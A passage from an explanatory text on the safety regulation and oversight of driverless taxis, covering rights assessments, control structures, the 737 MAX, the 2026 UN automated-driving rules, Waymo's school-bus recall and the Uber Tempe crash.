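The rights assessment applies more narrowly than the other duties. It covers only the listed uses of AI, and applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It excludes AI used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, including road traffic management.

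The AI Act's duty to carry out a rights assessment does not cover driverless taxis. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to vehicles, according to the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 109* (2026) requires the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes certain vehicle rules, but those requirements do not include a rights assessment. A bank will therefore have to carry out an assessment for software that scores loan applicants, but a company that runs driverless taxis throughout a city will not, unless the city makes one a condition of the company's licence.

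### Whether such effects fit on the same scale as injuries

Some of a product's effects on society end in injury or death. Suppose empty taxis circling the city centre delay ambulances by a minute on 500 urgent calls a year, and one in 100 of those patients dies because of the delay. The delays then kill five people a year, while the small fleet's crashes, at the EU figure, kill 0.37. With these invented numbers, the company would save far more lives by keeping its empty taxis out of the centre than by buying better sensors.

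The bias in the health-care algorithm can be partly converted into deaths in the same way. Black patients had worse blood pressure and blood sugar than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate from other studies that these gaps imply differences in mortality of 7.6 and 30 per cent respectively. To calculate how many deaths the software caused, they would also need to know how many lives a place in the programme saves.

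Other effects have no such link to injury. An old man is worse off if his bus service ends and he can no longer visit his sister. A woman is worse off if taxi cameras film her every time she leaves home. Economists can ask how much people would pay to avoid these effects, but poor people can pay less, so the answers would understate their losses. Lawyers also have no agreed way to measure how severely a system affects a right.

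Leaving such effects off the scale is also dangerous, because a manager who sees "0.37 deaths" next to "some loss of privacy" will probably act on the number. The company can at least report each effect in its own units, such as the number of people without a bus within 500 metres or the hours of recorded video, and show who bears it. Somebody still has to decide how many lost bus routes a saved life justifies, but they can then see what the decision involves.

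### Who has standing to judge

Under Article 27, the organisation that wants to use the system must carry out the assessment and send the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Under the amended Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain documents through that authority when their work requires it. Article 27 itself gives the people affected no formal role in the assessment.

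The people affected have a claim to be consulted because they bear the harm and know things the company does not. But a company can choose to consult people who are likely to agree with it, and a public meeting on a weekday evening will miss the night-shift workers who walk home among the taxis.

An elected council can decide for everybody, including those who did not take part, but it may decide badly for a minority. If most voters ride in taxis and few walk after dark, a majority could accept 10 more pedestrian deaths in return for 40 fewer deaths in vehicles. This is a good reason to fix a minimum level of protection for each group in advance and let the council decide only on protection above that level.

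Whoever judges a system also needs access to it. Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the bias because they had the software's inputs, scores and prediction target, and data on the patients' later health. They note that large-scale algorithms are usually proprietary, so independent researchers mostly have to infer from outside how they work. A residents' group with a right to comment but no data could report that the taxis seem dangerous at night, but if the company replied with its total of 70 deaths, the group could not show how many happened at night.

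### Whether impact assessments change designs

Irigoyen and colleagues find that methods for assessing AI risk often remain theoretical or specific to one field, without broad testing in real organisations. The EU duty has not yet started, so there is no record of its effects. Canada has required its questionnaire since 2019. The government publishes the results and can suspend projects that ignore the process. Both measures create incentives, but the best evidence of the questionnaire's effect would be a count of projects that changed after a poor score.

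Environmental impact assessment has a longer history. The United States has required it for major federal projects since 1970. Reviews have generally found that these assessments lead to modest changes in projects more often than to refusals. Modest changes can still be worthwhile, such as rerouting a road around a marsh.

The Obermeyer study is good evidence that examining effects on groups can lead to a better design, at least in a trial. But it was an independent investigation of software already in wide use, and an ordinary impact assessment could easily have missed the problem. A hospital might have listed Black patients as an affected group and asked the manufacturer whether the software was equally accurate for them. The manufacturer could truthfully have said yes, because the software predicted their costs as accurately as other patients'. Finding the bias required comparing how ill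 Black patients were with how ill other patients with the same score were.

Like a hazard log, an impact assessment can become paperwork that changes no decision. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, states that an assessment must inform the decision to use a system, not merely justify it later. A reviewer can check this by comparing dates and design versions. If the taxi company ordered its vehicles in March and assessed their effects in June, the assessment probably had little influence on the design.

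## Passing requirements and evidence between the levels

The taxi company now has a limit on deaths, a design, a safety case and an assessment of its effects on the city. Different people produced each of these, using what the others passed on to them. The engineer who tests the camera has probably never read the licence, and the official who grants it will never see the test images. The people who pass information between them can change the meaning of a requirement before it reaches the engineer, or leave out a warning that should reach the official.

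### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson built her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), around such links. Older models explain an accident as a chain of events, such as a worn hose, a leak and a fire. As Dobbe explains, investigators who follow the chain tend to stop at a technical fault or an operator's mistake and overlook the conditions behind it. Leveson asks which constraints should have kept the system safe and why nobody enforced them. STPA applies the same model before an accident happens.

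A controller in this model can be a computer, a person, a company or a ministry. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014), in *Safety management*, drew on their work for the Swedish energy company Vattenfall to list four conditions that any controller needs:

- *A preference*, or goal, which separates good outcomes from bad ones.
- *A model* of the system, which predicts what an action will do.
- *Observability*, so that the controller can find out what state the system is in.
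- *Controllability*, so that the controller's actions can change that state.

Someone adjusting a shower meets all four conditions. She wants warm water, knows which tap is hot, feels the temperature and can turn the tap. She can still scald herself if the pipe is long, because she keeps turning the tap while the hotter water is still in the pipe.

Dobbe applies the conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk-classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Officials could act, but they acted on illegitimate inputs, with no model of what a false accusation does to a family and no safeguard under which such harm counted as a failure.

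Several people often share one control task. In the 2012 conference version of *Safety management*, Wahlström and Rollenhagen note that control can break down if their models or preferences differ. They also accept that meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee safety, because someone can always suggest an unknown sequence of events that would still lead to an accident.

### Drawing the control structure

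Suppose the taxi company splits in two. A producer designs and builds the taxis, and an operator runs the fleet, cleans the lenses and employs the remote staff. To draw the control structure, an analyst puts each controller above whatever it controls, with an arrow down for each action and an arrow up for each report. The analyst then writes down the four conditions for each pair:

| Link | Goal | Model the controller holds | Action it can take | Report it receives |
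|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator to producer | At most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Safety case for version 12 | Grant, limit or withdraw approval | Crash reports, notices of design changes |
| Regulator to operator | Taxis run only in approved conditions | Operator's service plan | Restrict hours or streets, suspend the service | Monthly mileage and incidents |
| Producer to camera supplier | Camera misses at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | Supplier's test results | Reject a batch, change the specification | Defect reports, notices of software changes |
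| Producer to operator | Upkeep matches the safety case | Assumed cleaning and inspection intervals | Issue manuals and updates, block a software version | Maintenance records, vehicle data |
| Operator to taxis | Safe trips and few cancelled rides | Maps, weather forecast, status of each taxi | Send help, call a taxi back, halt the fleet | Live status, video, passengers' calls |

The operator's goal in the last row has two parts that will sometimes conflict. Wahlström and Rollenhagen point out that safety cannot be a controller's only preference, so an accurate diagram includes the controller's other preferences too.

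The table does not include the city council or the ambulance service, and in some states the law limits the council's role. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Texas forbids local governments to regulate driverless vehicles and that Californian local agencies have very limited authority over them. If empty driverless taxis delay ambulances in such a city, the council can see the problem but can't correct it. The state agency could correct it but may not be receiving data on ambulance times.

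### Auditing the diagram

An auditor can look for missing reports by checking that each downward arrow has an upward arrow showing whether the action worked. For example, the regulator bans the taxis from driving in snow, but the operator's monthly return has no line for journeys during which snow began. Without that line, the ban is what control engineers call open-loop control, in which the controller acts on past experience and gets no feedback. The auditor should also check that reports describe current conditions. Crash counts describe past performance, whereas the share of lenses cleaned on time gives some warning of future crashes.

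Models go out of date without anyone noticing, so each one needs a date and a list of what has changed since. The auditor can also question the people at each end of a link separately. Suppose the producer's safety case assumes that remote staff respond to a stopped taxi within 10 seconds, but the operator has cut the night shift and finds that they take 45. Each company's documents may be internally consistent, so the error will show only when somebody compares them.

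To check for slow responses, the auditor adds up the delays between a fault and its correction. Suppose a faulty update makes the taxis cause deaths at ten times the permitted rate. The operator reports deaths monthly, so a death goes unreported for 15 days on average. The regulator then takes 14 days to review the report, and carrying out an order takes two more. In those 31 days, a fleet of 1,000 taxis would cause about 0.3 deaths and a fleet of 100,000 about 31. The same procedure can therefore be adequate for the small fleet but far too slow for the large one. If the operator is allowed to withdraw the update itself and does so within two days, the large fleet would cause about two deaths. Whoever sees a problem first should therefore be allowed to take urgent action, which the regulator can review afterwards.

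Finally, the auditor checks that each controller can both maintain safety and restore it, which Wahlström and Rollenhagen call state control and transition control. For example, a regulator that can refuse an approval but can't suspend one has only state control.

A completed diagram can still give false confidence, because it shows that a report exists but not that anyone reads it. The auditor should therefore also trace a few real warnings, as Paté-Cornell suggests.

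### One requirement on its way down

The taxi's pedestrian requirement passes through five groups of people before it reaches a camera:

| Who states it | Requirement | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Taxis must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful person | |
| Regulator | At most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Who dies, and whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash |
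| Producer's safety team | At most 8 missed pedestrians per million conflicts | The assumed number of conflicts and the assumed share of misses that kill |
| Sensor team | At most 6 misses per million by camera and radar together | How speed and route could reduce the danger instead |
| Camera supplier | Detect 99.9 per cent of standing adults at 40 metres under street lights | The radar, and everyone who is not a standing adult |

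The first translation allows a lot of freedom. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the "competent and careful" standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Under the proposal, one manufacturer could compare its vehicle with a model of a reference driver and another could list the behaviour expected of a careful driver, so two vehicles could meet the same legal standard with different levels of safety.

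The last translation loses the limit on misses with a shared cause, and no supplier can restore it. If the camera and the radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, they stay within six joint misses per million only if no more than about 0.5 per cent of each sensor's misses have a shared cause. Neither supplier can test this without the other's sensor, so the producer has to keep that requirement and name somebody accountable for it.

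Each assumption also needs an owner. If the operator's route planners don't know that the eight-miss figure assumes 0.1 conflicts an hour, they may send taxis past three schools at closing time and still believe they are within the limit.

### One piece of evidence on its way up

The supplier tests its camera on 100,000 images of pedestrians, 10,000 of them taken at dusk. The camera misses 80 pedestrians, or 0.08 per cent, and passes because the limit is 0.1 per cent. But 60 of those misses are at dusk, where the camera misses 0.6 per cent of pedestrians, six times the limit.

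The supplier's engineer knows this and includes it in an appendix. Her company sends the producer a certificate with the overall figure. In its safety case, the producer cites the certificate as evidence that the camera meets its specification. The regulator states in its summary that the evidence is sufficient, and the public learns that the taxi has been approved.

Nobody in this chain has lied, but the overall figure holds only for the supplier's images. It is wrong for the taxis because they carry people home from work and out to restaurants, often at dusk. If 40 per cent of their pedestrian conflicts happen at dusk, the camera will miss about 0.25 per cent of the pedestrians they encounter, two and a half times its limit.

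The producer can prevent this by requiring results for each driving condition and the images of every miss, instead of a pass mark. That makes the file longer, and a regulator with a small staff can't examine every image for every part. A reasonable compromise is to send up the result for the worst condition along with the average, and let the reviewer demand the rest.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty reading from one sensor caused MCAS, the flight-control software, to push the nose down repeatedly.

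The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. The MCAS software compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Originally, it worked only in sharp turns at high speed, when both the g-force and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) were high, and it could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed a similar handling problem at low speed, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time. Boeing also removed the g-force condition, so a single angle-of-attack sensor could now trigger MCAS. If a pilot corrected the movement and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

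Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two grades below "catastrophic". US rules forbid a design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe, but the "major" classification allowed Boeing to rely on one sensor. The classification assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start correcting it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without reproducing the sensor fault that could cause this movement. On the accident flights, the fault also made the control column vibrate and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings. The crews had to work out which of several alarms mattered while the aircraft kept pitching down.

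The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some certification work to qualified Boeing employees, who check compliance on its behalf. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. The main argument for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know its designs far better than a government office could. But Boeing pays them, and in a 2016 company survey obtained by a committee of the US House of Representatives, 39 per cent of respondents reported potential undue pressure.

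Boeing also had a commercial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. According to notes from a 2013 meeting, describing MCAS as a new function could mean more certification work and more training.

The investigations identified several pieces of information that did not reach the people who needed them:

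| Information | Who had it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS now worked at low speed | Boeing and some FAA certification staff | The FAA group that decided on pilot training |
| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and judged the result catastrophic | Boeing, including four employees who acted for the FAA | The FAA |
| A warning that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing, from August 2017 | The FAA and airlines, until after the first crash |
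| MCAS existed | Boeing and the FAA | Most airline pilots, until after the first crash |
| Switching off the electric stabiliser motor had saved the aircraft on its previous flight | The Lion Air crew of 28 October | The mechanics that night and the crew next morning |

The FAA's training group agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual while it still believed the software worked only in unusual high-speed turns. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. An international team of aviation regulators found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. The FAA therefore had most of the facts, but its training group had an outdated understanding of the software.

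An incomplete report can stop evidence from passing between levels, as happened before the Lion Air crash. A sensor fitted the day before the crash read about 21 degrees too high. The crew on the next flight regained control by switching off the electric motor, as a third pilot in the cockpit had suggested. Their written report mentioned the airspeed and altitude warnings but left out the vibrating column and the moving stabiliser. Mechanics dealt with the reported faults, and the aircraft crashed after taking off the next morning.

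The response to the crash was also too slow. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, and Boeing began to change the software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand.

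A version of MCAS that compared two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes even if no reports had got through, and the redesigned software does compare them. Problems with maintenance and crew training also contributed, and US and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. But MCAS relied on a single sensor partly because information had not passed between the levels. An FAA specialist who knew how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, and how slowly a test pilot had reacted, would have had strong grounds to reject the "major" classification. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about such systems.

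### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted two sets of rules on automated driving that contain similar duties. One is a UN Regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement, which also suits countries such as the United States that do not approve vehicles before sale.

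The UN regulation, No. 185, was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an expected wait of about a month, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. If too few object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they will not apply it yet.

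The January draft requires the vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The rules do not turn this into one performance figure. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies the safety case as the centre of the approach. A Japanese official who helped to lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

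The three instruments support one another. The audit of the safety management system gives the authority a reason to trust the evidence in the safety case. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and report on their performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. If the safety case for the taxi assumes 0.1 pedestrian conflicts an hour and the fleet encounters 0.3, the reports should reveal the error. In terms of the four conditions, the careful driver supplies the goal, the safety case is the authority's model, the reports let the authority observe what happens, and the approval gives it the power to act.

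What the authority learns depends largely on which events the manufacturer has to report. One reportable event is a vehicle's failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition" when it needs to, which usually means coming to a controlled stop. In April 2026 SAE, the engineering society, pointed out that the text requires no such report if the vehicle does stop but in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). The manufacturer might therefore not have to report a taxi that stopped across the exit of a fire station, and the authority would learn of the problem only if the fire brigade reported it.

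In October 2026 the European Commission proposed closing another gap by adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, and it also proposed more uniform audits of safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcomed the UN regulations as the start of an evolving framework but warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

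A fair objection to this approach is that manufacturers write their own safety cases and choose many of their own measures. A fixed test is cruder, but everybody can see whether a vehicle passed. The rules therefore keep some tests, and manufacturers must combine simulation, track trials and driving on real roads. Relying more on argument also requires skilled authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), when Switzerland asked which authorities must have the competences listed in the regulation, the British representative replied that the requirement covers those that grant approvals, not those that receive them. A country that accepts foreign approvals therefore relies on the judgement of another country's reviewers.

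### Type approval and self-certification

The European Union uses type approval, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell the vehicle. In the United States, manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards and require a recall if it finds a defect.

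The standards do not explicitly cover driverless systems. A manufacturer can truthfully certify a taxi's seat belts and brakes while nobody in the federal government has examined whether the software notices pedestrians. States fill part of this gap in different ways. Ahsan and colleagues sorted most of the ten jurisdictions they studied into three groups, as the rules stood in January 2026:

| Approach | Examples | What the operator must do |
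|---|---|---|
| Existing law only | Georgia, North Carolina | Register and insure the vehicle, obey federal standards and state traffic law |
| Self-certification to the state | Arizona, Washington | Also file a plan for dealing with the police, certify compliance and report incidents |
| Permit | California, Pennsylvania, Texas, District of Columbia | Also obtain permission before operating |

Rules differ widely within the groups. California has separate permits for each phase of testing and deployment, and a company that carries passengers needs approval from two agencies. Texas, which began to require authorisation only in September 2025, has much briefer rules.

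Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, has tested the federal part of the arrangement. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, and told NHTSA that they met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on its decision that certain standards did not apply.

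The word "applicable" leaves the manufacturer a lot to decide. If a standard requires a mirror so that the driver can see behind the car, the manufacturer of a driverless car can reasonably argue that the rule has no purpose. It would be harder to dismiss a standard that measures braking by how hard somebody presses a pedal, because passengers still need a car without a pedal to stop. *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes NHTSA's earlier study of how 81 of its standards apply to unusual designs, so the difficulty was already known. The inquiry is not a finding that Tesla broke a rule, but it shows the order of events under self-certification, where the regulator began to examine Tesla's reasoning on the day that passengers could begin to ride.

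The main argument for type approval is that the authority studies the reasoning first, so it can have mistakes corrected before the cars leave the factory. Mutual recognition also saves manufacturers from repeating the process in every country. This matters to companies that fear national rules will shut them out of markets, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports.

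However, type approval takes time and may keep a safer vehicle off the road while people die in ordinary crashes. Approval can also give false assurance. Regulators certified the 737 MAX before it carried passengers, but their assessment depended on the information that had reached them. A vehicle whose software changes every month also soon differs from the one the authority examined.

Self-certification avoids the queue and leaves responsibility with the manufacturer, which can't defend itself by pointing to an official's signature. It also lets a small agency concentrate on the designs that worry it, as NHTSA did with the Cybercab. But it works only if the standards cover the real danger and the agency learns of problems quickly, so crash reports matter more than they do under type approval. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) sought to extend its crash-reporting programme for three years with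 reduced requirements, arguing that shorter reports would lighten the burden on companies and concentrate on safety-critical information. That may be right, but the agency could no longer use any category it drops to check a manufacturer's claims.

Comparing road deaths in Europe and the United States can't show which system is better, because the two regions also differ in speed limits, vehicle size and how far people drive. For driverless taxis, the systems also differ less than their names suggest, because a self-certifying country could still require a safety case and an audited safety management system, using the Global Technical Regulation as a starting text. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin a process for adopting all or part of such a regulation, or explain in writing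 why it cannot.

The United States has so far moved towards guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA invited comments in July 2026 on possible guidance chapters about safety cases, safety management systems and remote assistance, with comments open until July 2027. NHTSA's earlier guidance on automated driving was not binding. If the new chapters are not binding either, a manufacturer could ignore them and still certify its vehicles.

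## Monitoring the system in service and investigating accidents

The taxi company's safety case contains predictions, such as how often a taxi will encounter a pedestrian in danger and how often it will fail to detect one. Once the taxis carry passengers, the company can compare these predictions with what happens. If it notices a new fault quickly, it may be able to correct it before anyone dies.

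### The cost of delay

Suppose a software update adds 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour. With 1,000 taxis in use for 10 hours a day, the fleet runs for 10,000 hours a day, so the fault causes 0.01 expected deaths a day:

Corrected in 3 days: 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 deaths

Corrected in 90 days: 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 deaths

If the taxis exactly met the EU figure before the update, the fault has made them 11 times as dangerous. Even so, the small fleet has a 41 per cent chance (e^(−0.9)) of going 90 days without a death from the fault, so a company that monitors only deaths could easily miss it for months.

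Counting missed pedestrians works faster. In the pedestrian budget, 1 miss in 20 is fatal, so if the fault acts by making taxis miss people, it causes about one extra miss every five days. A fleet that just meets the budget has about three misses a year. The company can choose how many events it will wait for before it acts:

| The company acts on | Average time until it acts | Extra deaths expected by then | False alarms in a fleet without the fault |
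|---|---|---|---|
| The first death | About 90 days | 0.9 | One every 2 years and 9 months |
| The second miss within 30 days | About 10 days | 0.1 | One every 19 months |
| The first miss | About 5 days | 0.05 | Three a year |

Waiting for a second miss adds about 0.05 expected deaths and avoids most of the false alarms. For the fleet of 100,000, where misses occur a hundred times as often, the company would need a different rule, such as comparing each week's count with the usual count.

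### Which signals come before accidents

Besides missed pedestrians, the company can count near misses, traffic violations, wrong answers from remote staff, and overdue inspections. These counts can reveal the gradual drift that Rasmussen described.

Antonsson (2022), in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*, argues that waiting for collision statistics is ethically unacceptable because people must be hurt first, and that near misses predict collisions effectively. The ethical argument is sound, but a near-miss count is useful only if it rises when the real danger does. Antonsson works for Streetscope, which sells a measure of this kind, so a buyer should check the predictive claim against its own fleet's crashes.

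Some counts are easy to improve without making anything safer. California requires companies that test automated cars to report each year how often the driving system disengaged. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a criticism of this rule in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). A company can reduce its count by letting the system drive closer to the limit of its abilities, while a cautious company whose system hands control to the driver early will look worse.

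The taxis also cannot report a pedestrian they never detected. The company therefore needs observers who do not depend on its sensors, such as the police, hospitals, bus drivers with cameras, and residents with a telephone number to call.

### Who hears about a fault, and what happens next

The company should fix its responses in advance, for the same reason that it settles who can stop a release. The taxi company might use these:

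| Trigger | Action | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| One missed pedestrian, nobody hurt | Review the recording within a day | Safety team; regulator in the next regular report |
| Two misses within 30 days | Stop new software releases and keep taxis out of the conditions involved, such as dusk | Regulator the next day; supplier of the part concerned |
| A fault that could kill and is present in every taxi | Return to the previous software and declare a recall | Regulator the same day; other operators with the same software |
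| A danger that the company can neither explain nor confine | Let taxis finish their trips, then halt the fleet | Regulator, city and emergency services at once |

In the United States, a recall is a formal process in which a manufacturer reports a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. Driverless cars usually receive the remedy as a software update, without going to a garage.

Restricting a system's operation can protect people while engineers develop a fix. In June 2026 Waymo found that its cars might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed. NHTSA (2026) records that the company changed where its cars could operate while it developed a fix. The cars returned to freeways on 25 June. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that two months earlier Waymo had tightened its weather controls on the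 same day as a bad-weather incident. Waymo then issued an interim software update and a recall.

Like the UN rules, US rules require companies to report certain events. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA (2026), the company told the agency that day and filed the required report five days later. The agency then opened an investigation. This duty works well for collisions, but a car can break an important safety rule many times without hitting anyone.

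### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys new driverless software widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the stop arm retracts |
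| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent software update |
| 5–17 November | The update reaches all affected cars |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks about 19 incidents recorded by the Austin school district in Texas |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped school bus in Austin |
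| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall remedy was adequate |

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features that kept the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses, and they had not caused this behaviour before. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then calculated that they might be blocking the bus they had stopped for, and moved off to get out of its way. As in the Mars Polar Lander accident, no part had broken. Testing only the existing features or only the new prediction method could have missed the problem.

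Waymo's own monitoring detected the event on 22 September. The company decided on the urgent update 38 days later and finished installing it 56 days after the detection, even though it had good data and could update every car remotely. Over those 56 days, the police issued 12 citations that Waymo has linked to the fault, and no collisions resulted. The same delay with the invented fault above would lead to 0.56 expected deaths in the small fleet.

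NHTSA, the regulator, learned of the problem from the media. The document that opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no incident reports from the manufacturer and one media report of a car in Atlanta on 22 September. The car had driven around the front of a bus while children were getting off. The agency judged that similar incidents were likely to have happened earlier because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

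The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were collecting and dropping off children. The head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo by email whether it had done so or planned to, whether it had a software fix, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to restrict its service, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. The restriction would have been crude but quick to introduce, and would have applied for only a few hours a day. In Waymo's favour, nobody had been hurt, and some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's Safety Board considered data on how often human drivers do so before it decided on the recall.

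The incident of 12 January had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for the bus and queried a remote assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. An update that stopped the car from taking into account whether it was blocking the bus could not prevent this error. Waymo would also have to consider what the assistant could see, how long they had to answer, and whether one mistaken answer should be enough to override a car that has correctly stopped.

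In November 2026, NHTSA reopened the case with a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will assess the remedy and the causes of the later incidents. Opening it does not mean that NHTSA has found the remedy failed.

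The fact that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software update is weak evidence about the update's effect, because the periods before and after it differ in length. Only eight weeks separate the first known incident from the end of the update, and the query opened more than 50 weeks after that. If NHTSA counted incidents through both periods and found just over half in the second, the weekly rate would have fallen by about 84 per cent. If it found 90 per cent in the second, the rate would have risen. School holidays and changes in the fleet's mileage also complicate the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA marked the totals as confidential in its filing, so outsiders can't calculate the rate.

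The public figures are also inconsistent. Wilson dates all 19 Austin incidents to after the update, but NHTSA was already reporting 19 a week after the update was complete, and Waymo's 12 citations all date from before then. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it. The buses' own cameras would provide a better count.

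### The Tempe crash, from the car to the state

An investigator of the January incident could stop at the remote assistant's mistake or go on to ask why the system depended on one answer. The NTSB faced a similar choice after a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The board investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

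At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. She died at the scene. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. Similarly, the invented taxi restarted its half-second wait when a woman reappeared from behind a van.

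The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. By then, braking within the software's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to reduce the impact. Instead, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds, and phone records show that a television programme was streaming. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

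Rasmussen's AcciMap is a diagram that arranges causes by level and uses arrows to show how each contributed to others. The table also arranges the NTSB's findings by level, but uses its last column instead of arrows.

| Level | Decision or condition | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | NHTSA asked for voluntary safety self-assessments and did not evaluate them | States had no federal judgement of a company's test plans |
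| State government | Arizona required no application for tests with an operator on board | No state reviewer examined how Uber would keep operators attentive |
| Company management | Uber's group had no safety division or safety plan, and its head of operations doubled as safety manager | Risk assessment and supervision were weak |
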